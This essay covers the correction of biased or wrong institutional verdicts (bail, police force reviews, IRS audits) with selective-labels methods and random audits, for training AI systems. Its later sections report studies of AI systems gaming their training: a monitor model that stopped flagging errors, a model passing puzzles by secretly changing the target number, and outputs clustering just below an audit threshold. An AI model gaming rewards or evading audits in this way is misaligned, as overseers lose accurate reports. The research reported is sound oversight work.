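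The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Arnold and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that, if all defendants were released, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be re-arrested. They set the algorithm to recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the same share the real judges released. Although race was not among its inputs, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for about three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations.

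The method doesn't require a strict judge to jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, which helps because real judges disagree about individuals. It does depend on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judges. Three ways of drawing that line gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points, so the choice made little difference here. Using only released defendants' outcomes would have given an answer just 1.2 points lower, a small error, although selective labels can in theory cause serious ones.

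This result is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' report that their model could reduce failures without much change in the racial make-up of the jail population. They compared the model with the judges, while Arnold and colleagues compared white and Black defendants under the model, and an algorithm can discriminate even if it is about as unequal as the judges it replaces.

Counting re-arrests as misconduct also brings back the problem of using arrests to measure crime. If the police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, then defendants of different races with the same measured potential for misconduct differ in their actual potential, and extrapolation doesn't correct for this.

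### Bounds when assumptions are weak

An analyst who doesn't trust the trend line can still work out a range. The lenient judge jailed 10 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released missed court. If the judge had released everyone, between 18 and 28 would have missed court. The stricter judge jailed 20 of 100, and 14 of those released missed court, which gives a range of 14 to 34. If the judges saw similar defendants, both ranges contain the true figure.

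Records from less lenient judges can narrow the range further. Suppose a third judge released 85 people and 22 of them failed. The true figure must be at least 22, and the most lenient judge's records show that it can't exceed 28. Chen and colleagues prove that combining judges' records in this way gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions.

They also trained models to perform as well as possible in the worst case within the range. On the loan data, these models beat models trained only on the accepted applications, and the advantage grew as the simulated officers relied more on the hidden factor. The worst-case models even beat those that used the exact formula when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula divides one estimate by another, which magnifies small errors.

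Outside knowledge can greatly narrow the range of possible rates. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) modelled breast cancer risk among 54,746 younger British women. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer. From the data alone, the rate among the rest could be anywhere from zero to 100%. But the overall rate is about 2% according to published statistics, which implies about 1% among the women who had no mammogram.

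Balachandar and colleagues also assumed that some facts about a woman affect whether she gets tested only through her risk of disease. Her height may be one example, since a doctor has no other reason to consider it. In simulations where the true answer was known, each of the two assumptions generally made the estimates more accurate.

Even wide bounds can sometimes settle a practical question. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate than an existing one for both of two groups without being less fair. They make no assumptions about why some outcomes are missing. Instead, they give the existing algorithm the best possible case by filling in every missing outcome as if it had been right. If another algorithm still beats it, nobody can defend the existing one by pointing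 to the missing data.

Suppose a rule refuses loans to all 100 applicants of a certain type. In the past, officers accepted 60 such applicants, and 55 of them repaid. Even on the assumption most favourable to the rule, that the other 40 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone is wrong 55 times and accepting everyone is wrong only 45 times. If officers had accepted only 20 applicants and 19 had repaid, the data could not show that the rule was worse than accepting everyone, because the other 80 might all have defaulted.

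Liu and colleagues show how to replace an existing algorithm that fails this test with a single one that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and a definition of fairness based on how often each group receives a given decision, which an analyst can check without outcome data. It doesn't apply if some types of case have no observed outcomes. Applications to real data are still under way.

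An analyst can also use bounds to decide which outcomes to collect next. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which bounds the average loss in the worst cases, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty collecting each one would remove relative to its cost.

### When the experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among experts to fill in some missing labels. They train a model to predict what experts will decide, which is possible because every case has a decision even if it has no outcome. Where the predicted chance of selection is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they assume the experts are right and enter the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome. They can then reweight what remains, since the types of case that had no labels now have some.

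One test of this method used 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome is whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. Filling in labels barely changed overall accuracy, probably because workers confidently dismissed very few reports.

The method helped much more in a version of the experiment with partly artificial labels. In that version, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the reports that workers had dismissed, and testing it on investigated reports didn't reveal the problem. But the researchers had constructed the labels so that workers were always right about the reports they dismissed, so the experiment shows how much the method can help when its central assumption is true.

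De-Arteaga and colleagues' method offers no protection when experts share a mistake. They acknowledge this and leave "shared misconceptions or biases" to future work. They do suggest a useful check, which is to compare the model of the experts with the model of the outcomes. If experts confidently dismiss a kind of case that the outcome model predicts to be risky, then the experts, the model, or both are wrong.

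Filling in labels this way replaces a missing outcome with a label based on the institution's verdicts. New York's police supervisors approve nearly every stop, so a model of their decisions would predict approval with high confidence for nearly all of them. The method would then label those stops lawful, probably including most of the ones the retired judges faulted.

Medicine has a similar problem with patients who survive a cardiac arrest in a coma, because doctors' expectations can determine whether anyone learns how well a patient would have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts judge these unobserved outcomes. The paper warns that the assumptions needed to infer them from the data are hard to justify when the outcomes are missing because of the judgments the model is meant to support.

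### Applying the methods to force rulings

Nearly all of this work assumes that an observed label is the true label, an assumption Chen and colleagues state explicitly. This is reasonable for bail, because a released defendant either comes to court or doesn't, whatever the judge expected. It is harder to justify when the label is a reviewer's ruling that an officer's use of force was justified, because usually no later event confirms or contradicts the ruling. A lawsuit or new medical evidence casts doubt on a few such rulings, but those cases aren't typical.

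Suppose an analyst tries contraction on a lenient reviewer who approved 90 of 100 uses of force. The model picks the 10 approved cases it scores as most doubtful. The analyst then needs to count how many of the 10 were really improper, but the records list none as improper because the reviewer approved them all. A model that found 10 false approvals would get the same score as one that picked 10 approved cases at random. The analyst could ask a stricter reviewer about the 10 cases, but would then learn only how well the model predicts that reviewer's verdicts.

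Using leniency as an instrument fails for a related reason. A bail judge affects only whether an outcome is observed, but the reviewer in a force case writes the label. The formula also divides the difference in failures between two reviewers by the difference in the number of outcomes observed, so it is undefined if both reviewers rule on every case, because the second difference is zero.

Extrapolation can't recover which uses of force were proper. It makes sense for release decisions because the trend can be extended to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, which would reveal every outcome. But a reviewer who approved every use of force, or condemned every one, would reveal nothing about which were proper.

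Selective-labels methods can still give bounds, but very wide ones. If every Los Angeles ruling on lethal force might be wrong, the number of officers who broke policy could be from 0 to all 213. An analyst could narrow this to between 60 and 120 by assuming that reviewers never fault a proper shooting and catch at least half of the improper ones, but nothing in the rulings supports either assumption.

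Liu and colleagues' test has the same weakness. It counts the existing algorithm as right wherever a label is missing. If every label is in doubt, the test cannot rule out that the algorithm was right every time.

Knowing the overall rate helps more. If the New York monitor's overall rate for the first half of 2025 is right, supervisors wrongly approved at least 10 of every 100 stops, but an analyst can't tell from the rate which ones. Identifying them would require an assumption like the one about height, for example that some fact affects supervisors' rulings only through whether the stop was lawful. That assumption would be hard to defend when supervisors know the officers they are judging.

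Expert consistency is the most dangerous method in this setting because it treats agreement among reviewers as proof of accuracy. If reviewers all excuse the same conduct, the method counts their verdicts as accurate.

Some police decisions have outcomes that don't depend on a reviewer. A search either turns up a weapon or doesn't. Officers learn this only about people they search, so the bail methods could help predict what searches of other people would find. But the supervisor has to judge whether a search was lawful, and a search that turns up a weapon can still be unlawful.

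The methods can also estimate missing rulings. Suppose a police department randomly assigns complaints to two intake officers, who decide which ones deserve a full investigation. The first forwards 60 of 100 complaints, and investigators sustain 6 of them, or 10%. The second forwards 80 of 100, and investigators sustain 7, or 8.75%. Extending a straight line through these two rates gives an estimate of about 7.5 sustained complaints per 100 if investigators looked at every complaint. This is useful if the department wants to know how many complaints it screens out that investigators would have sustained. But if investigators miss half of the real misconduct, the true figure is at least 15, and the department could not tell this from the extrapolation.

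### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases

The part of the bail research that carries over best is the comparison between decision-makers. Suppose a department assigns force cases to two reviewers at random, and over many cases one faults 5% of officers while the other faults 15%. The cases are similar, so the difference must come from the reviewers. If the policy has one right answer in each case, then

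first reviewer's error rate + second reviewer's error rate ≥ 15% − 5%

where an error rate is the share of all cases that a reviewer gets wrong. At least one of them must therefore be wrong in 5% of cases or more. An analyst can work this out without knowing the true status of a single case. Repeating the comparison by type of force or by district would show where the rulings depend most on who made them.

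Random assignment may be hard to find. Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could suit police officers and government benefits examiners, if assignment is close to random and the outcome can be measured for the people selected. Comparing reviewers requires only near-random assignment. New York's supervisors don't meet that condition because they review their own officers, and a sergeant who flags many stops may simply lead a team that makes bad ones. In Los Angeles, the board that reviews shootings has a rotating membership, which might be close to random if nobody chooses members to suit the case. But Los Angeles had only 34 shootings in 2023, far too few to measure any member's leniency precisely. A complaints agency that assigned thousands of cases to investigators by rota would be a better place to try the comparison.

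Comparing a stricter reviewer with a more lenient one can't show which is right. The stricter one may be catching misconduct that the other misses, or faulting officers who did nothing wrong. The comparison also can't detect errors that the reviewers share. Two sergeants who each approved nearly every stop would look consistent even if many of those stops were unlawful.

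## How can wrong verdicts be found and corrected before training?

Finding the mistakes that an institution's reviewers share requires information from outside their verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a version of this for reinforcement learning in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They considered a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The checker gives the same marks as it would if every accepted answer were correct, so no program that reads only the training record, however complete, can tell the two situations apart.

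The most direct outside information comes from a random audit sample, which the developer sends for re-review.

### Estimating the error rates

Say a developer picks 600 of a police department's stops by chance and sends them to retired judges. The sample has to include stops that the department approved, since every false approval is among them. The judges find 66 of the 600 unlawful, or 11%, which is about the rate the monitor found in New York. The usual 95% margin of error is

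1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 600) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 points either way. The margin depends on how many stops the judges re-review and hardly at all on how many the department has on file. Halving it takes four times as many re-reviews.

The false-approval rate *a* is harder to estimate precisely because it is a share of only the 66 unlawful stops. If the department approved 60 of them, *a* is about 91%, with a margin of error of 7 points. Estimating *a* to within 2.5 points would take about 500 unlawful stops, which means re-reviewing about 4,600 stops in all. The false-rejection rate *b* is a share of the other 534 stops. If the department rejected five of those, *b* is about 1%, with a margin of error of less than a point.

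The developer can get more out of the same budget by sampling rare verdicts more heavily, provided each case's chance of selection is known. In this made-up example, outsiders re-review a tenth of a department's approvals and half of its rejections:

| First verdict | Rulings | Re-reviewed | Overturned | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 950 | 95 | 12 | 12 × 10 = 120 false approvals |
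| Improper | 50 | 25 | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 false rejections |

The re-review found 12 false approvals and 20 correct rejections. Each re-reviewed approval stands for ten approvals and each re-reviewed rejection for two, so the department wrongly approved about 120 acts and correctly rejected about 40. The share of acts it should have rejected but approved, *a*, is therefore 120 out of 160, or 75%. A developer who forgot the weights would calculate *a* as 12 out of 32, or 38%.

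### Correcting the reward

With constant error rates, an action's average reward is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. Solving for *p*, its chance of being proper, gives

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

An approval earns 1 and a rejection earns −1. If reviewers never reject a proper act but approve half of all improper ones, a proper act always earns 1. An improper act earns 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0.

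This works only if *a* and *b* are right for the kind of case the system is dealing with. In the earlier example of actions A and B, reviewers approved 20% of A's errors and 90% of B's, or 67% on average. Using that average in the formula still favours B, the worse action:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average reward, uncorrected | 0.84 | 0.96 |
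| Corrected with the average *a* of 67% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Corrected with each action's own *a* | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the training method that Rad and colleagues studied, using one pair of rates for everything would usually change nothing, because the method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. These two steps cancel both parts of the correction.

Each kind of case therefore needs its own random sample, and the developer has to guess which kinds matter. If the developer divides cases by type of force but the reviewers' mistakes depend on the officer's influence, the corrected rewards will be right on average for each type but still too high for influential officers.

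The formula also fails when the verdicts carry almost no information. With the New York supervisors' error rates from 2022, an approved stop would receive a reward of about 2 and a rejected one about −98, so a handful of rejections would dominate the training. If the true value of 1 − *a* − *b* were slightly below zero, the correction would push training in the wrong direction.

### Correcting case by case

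Another method needs no error rates and no list of kinds. It keeps the institution's verdict for every case and adds the re-review's disagreement, scaled up by the chance of selection:

corrected label = verdict + (R / π) × (re-review − verdict)

Here *R* is 1 if the developer sent the case for re-review and 0 if not, and π is the chance of sending it. Suppose the institution approved an improper act, and the case has a one in ten chance of re-review. The label stays at 1 nine times out of ten and becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 the other time. The average is 0, the correct label for an improper act.

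*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) proves that this type of correction is unbiased whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as every group of cases has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. For example, the correction remains unbiased if a reviewer excuses only well-connected officers, even if the developer never considered influence as a factor.

The drawback is noise. A label of −9 is a very large correction to a single case, and *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that results become unstable when cases have a very small chance of being selected. Collecting more of the institution's own verdicts stops helping beyond a point, because the number of re-reviews limits how far the uncertainty can fall.

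### Auditing while a system trains

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting of this kind for training AI systems. One model answers questions and a second flags the answers it thinks are wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, which might be a person or a more expensive automated procedure. Each unflagged answer goes to the judge with some fixed probability, say 5%. The draw happens after the answer and the decision whether to flag it are final, and neither model can see the draw. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward.

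To estimate how well the system is doing, the developer then counts each flagged answer once and each judged but unflagged answer 20 times. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody should record an unjudged answer as correct. They also note that the estimate is unbiased only for the verdicts the judge would give, which may be wrong.

The main experiments did not use this protocol, but one of them shows why it might be needed. In that experiment, a pair of models trained on programming problems under a fixed set of rewards. As the first model improved, the second could earn less reward by checking, and midway through training it declined to flag 99.7% of the time. Random review would still have exposed some of the errors it let through.

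Moya and colleagues tested partial auditing. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, though only 2.2% were correct. They then audited each accepted answer with a 25% chance and adjusted training to push the model away from the errors they found. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. The audits were never wrong, so these results are close to a best case.

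The noise from weighting can harm training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to use the same audit budget on arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass by secretly changing the target number. Two unbiased, weighted corrections reduced the cheating but left the model roughly 6 to 12 points less accurate than a targeted scheme did, which started with the puzzles that had the fewest passing answers. Auditing every passing answer gave accuracy within about two points of the targeted scheme, so the weighted corrections probably did worse because they were noisier.

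*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found random and targeted audits about equally efficient per audit when a model was trained against a reward model. As the model's behaviour changed, the share of answers audited under the targeted scheme rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected landed just below the score that triggered an audit. A targeted scheme also can't estimate how often reviewers are wrong about cases it has no chance of selecting. A developer could reasonably use most of its audits on suspicious cases and keep a small random sample for measuring *a* and *b*.

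### What random tax audits revealed

Nearly all audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are *operational*, meaning that a rule, a risk score or an examiner picked out the return. For years, the IRS has also run a research programme in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues combined about 780,000 operational audits of returns for 2014 with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

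Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. When the researchers grouped claimants by how much tax they had underreported, the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group, so differences in underreporting alone didn't explain the gap. This comparison needed the random audits to estimate underreporting among everyone, because the operational audits reveal it only for people the IRS chose to audit.

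They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Targeting overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these claimants does, selected Black claimants more often than others. Targeting the most unpaid tax of any kind selected them less often, because the people who underreported most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. So the disparity came largely from the choice of what to target, and more operational audits of the same type would not have revealed that.

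Operational audits would also make poor training labels. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of these claimants by mail, and it generally disallows the claim if the claimant doesn't reply in time. Some of those who don't reply were presumably entitled to the money but didn't understand the letter. A model trained on the results would learn to classify people who don't answer letters as overclaiming.

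Random audits also miss errors. GAO reports that the IRS adjusts its research audit results for underreporting that examiners missed. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. By the IRS's estimate, its most careful examiners found only about half of the lost tax, and the agency had not studied why they missed the rest.

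The IRS is also piloting the use of AI to choose returns for the research audits. That could make the audits more efficient, but the sample will stay useful for this purpose only if every return keeps a known chance of selection. The agency may need the sample more than before, because it had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and many were for tax compliance and detecting fraud (GAO, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management*, 2026). Audits still fall mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers (Hood, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, 2026), so ordinary audit results contain little about anyone in between.

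### Outcomes from outside the institution

Some evidence comes from people who never see the institution's verdict. Employers send the IRS a record of the wages they paid, so the agency can correct a mismatched tax return without an audit. This works well for wages but less well for business income, which other people report less fully and which accounts for much of the largest underreporting in Elzayn and colleagues' data.

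In police cases, outside records can at least test the facts behind a ruling. Graham and colleagues compare searches seen on body-camera video with the officers' records of the same traffic stops. If an officer recorded that a driver consented to a search, but the video shows that nobody asked, a ruling that relied on consent is probably wrong. Hospital records could similarly test claims about a disputed injury. These checks cover only some cases, and often not typical ones, so they are better for finding particular errors than for estimating *a*.

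Comparing the existing verdicts of strict and lenient reviewers requires no re-review. If they differ widely on a type of case, that type is a good place to spend the audit budget.

### Labels from people with different standpoints

For the Los Angeles traffic-stop project, Graham and colleagues hired people to watch footage of 1,000 stops and describe what happened. They recruited people of different races, ages and experiences with the police, and made a particular effort to include former officers and people who had been arrested or imprisoned. They trained people with similar backgrounds together in small groups, so that nobody would talk anyone else out of an opinion.

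Two or three people rated each of 295 videos on questions such as how respectful the officer was and how threatened the driver felt. On some of these questions, ratings depended as much on the rater as on the video. Raters disagreed much less about whether anyone had been searched. A developer could therefore ask re-reviewers about facts and judgments separately, and expect one person's answer to be enough for many of the facts.

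A Dallas study seems to suggest otherwise. In *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), 30 community members, 13 police supervisors and 23 academics and students rated officers' fairness and respect in ten videos. The groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, with no statistically significant differences. An AI tool built for the project gave a similar median of 89.5.

But the researchers chose the ten videos deliberately and recruited whoever was available, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two results are also compatible, because the Los Angeles analysis measured differences between individuals while the Dallas one compared groups, and people can disagree a lot within groups whose medians match.

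If viewers disagree because they hold different standards, a majority vote picks the standard that most of the panel holds. Graham and colleagues want models to learn the range of opinions instead. That suits questions about respect, but if a model has to predict whether a stop was lawful, someone still has to decide which standard applies.

### Does an AI second reader help?

A language model could re-read every file for a small fraction of what retired judges would cost. This would be a useful check if the model's mistakes were unrelated to the first reader's, but there is good evidence that they are related when the first reader is also an AI.

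Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models. Decision models choose from a fixed set of answers and output a confidence level, without writing out any reasoning. The test used 5,003 questions about student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot conversations that people had already judged.

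The two kinds of model often give the same wrong answers, even though they work very differently. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

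As a result, sending the uncertain cases to a second model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single model, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared "errors" may come from the human labels, since the models might have read an essay scale differently from the people who used it. The questions were also very different from use-of-force files. Still, a developer shouldn't take agreement between two AI readers as strong evidence that a verdict is right.

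An AI reader can safely help to choose which cases people re-review. The developer might give the cases the AI flags as suspicious a 50% chance of selection and all others 5%, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The resulting estimates of the error rate become more precise if the AI is good at spotting doubtful verdicts. They stay unbiased even if the AI misses the same false approvals as the reviewers, because those cases still have a 5% chance of selection and are weighted to match.

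### Overruling only with evidence

A second reader can also replace correct verdicts with wrong ones. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested a rule meant to prevent this. In each of 96 tasks, a reviewing model saw a proposal to adopt one of seven policies. The chosen policy had to protect one particular person's interests and, within that limit, come as close as possible to what the whole group wanted.

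When the reviewer's recommendation was final, each of the two models that Ali tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. Under the alternative rule, a recommendation took effect only if the reviewer showed that the proposal broke the protective limit and that the recommended replacement didn't. A program checked the figures the reviewer cited against the task. Under this rule, the models made none of the correct proposals worse, and they reached the best policy as often as before when a proposal did break the limit.

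The rule also blocked improvements to proposals that were acceptable but not the best. This did little harm in these tasks, but in a second set, about choosing public projects, the rule cut the share of such proposals that ended at the best option by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

Simply telling the reviewer that it could leave the proposal unchanged was less reliable. In a further test with 48 correct proposals, Qwen kept all of them and Mistral replaced all of them.

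A rule like this would suit institutional verdicts on requirements that a program or a clerk can check, such as whether an officer filed a stop report or gave a warning on camera. It is less clear what would count as checkable proof that a shooting was unnecessary. The rule also favours the institution's original verdict. If the file omits the evidence against an approval, as the summary of the Watson shooting in Los Angeles did, nobody can produce the proof needed to overrule it. A developer who used the rule for all re-reviews would probably introduce few false rejections but leave many false approvals uncorrected.

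### Who counts as the better judge?

All these corrections replace the institution's opinion with the re-reviewers'. If the re-reviewers make systematic errors, the corrected labels will contain those errors too, and the calculations won't reveal them.

Random mistakes matter too when misconduct is rare. In the rough calculation about New York's retired judges, if they wrongly faulted 6% of lawful stops, those mistakes would make up more than half of the stops they faulted. Having a second person judge some of the same cases without seeing the first verdict would reveal random errors like these, but not a bias that both people share.

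A police department may object that outside re-reviewers don't understand the job. Where there is video, medical records or other outside evidence, the developer can partly test this objection by checking whether that evidence supports the re-reviewers more often than the department when they disagree. The developer also has to decide in advance whether re-reviewers apply the constitutional test or the department's own policy. Re-reviewers who answer to the institution may have reasons to find few errors, as the attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

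Careful re-review is expensive. Graham and colleagues spent about $600,000 on wages to review 1,000 traffic stops, or $600 a stop. At that price, the 600-case sample would cost $360,000, and the 4,600 re-reviews needed for a precise estimate of *a* would cost about $2.8 million. Their viewers recorded far more than a single verdict, so a simpler re-review should be cheaper. But a developer who needs separate rates for ten kinds of case will still have to spend a lot.

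### When the institution controls the files

The developer usually needs the institution's permission to see the cases. Graham and colleagues had the support of the Los Angeles police commission and the department's leaders. They warn that agencies may hold "veto power" over what researchers can see and potentially over how researchers measure it.

An institution can also weaken an audit by withholding part of the sample. If a department fails to produce 60 of the 600 files and re-reviewers find 59 unlawful stops in the other 540, the rate appears to be 11%. But the missing files could contain from 0 to 60 unlawful stops, so the rate for the full sample is between 10% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. A developer who replaced the missing files with others without disclosing it would hide this uncertainty.

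The department shouldn't draw the sample, and it shouldn't learn which cases were chosen until its verdicts are final. Otherwise supervisors could review those cases more carefully, and the audit would measure how well they review when they know they are being audited.

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. If an officer doesn't report a stop, it can't appear in a sample drawn from the list of verdicts. To find such stops, the developer would have to sample from records that exist whether or not the officer filed a report, such as emergency-call logs or the camera footage that New York's monitor checks.
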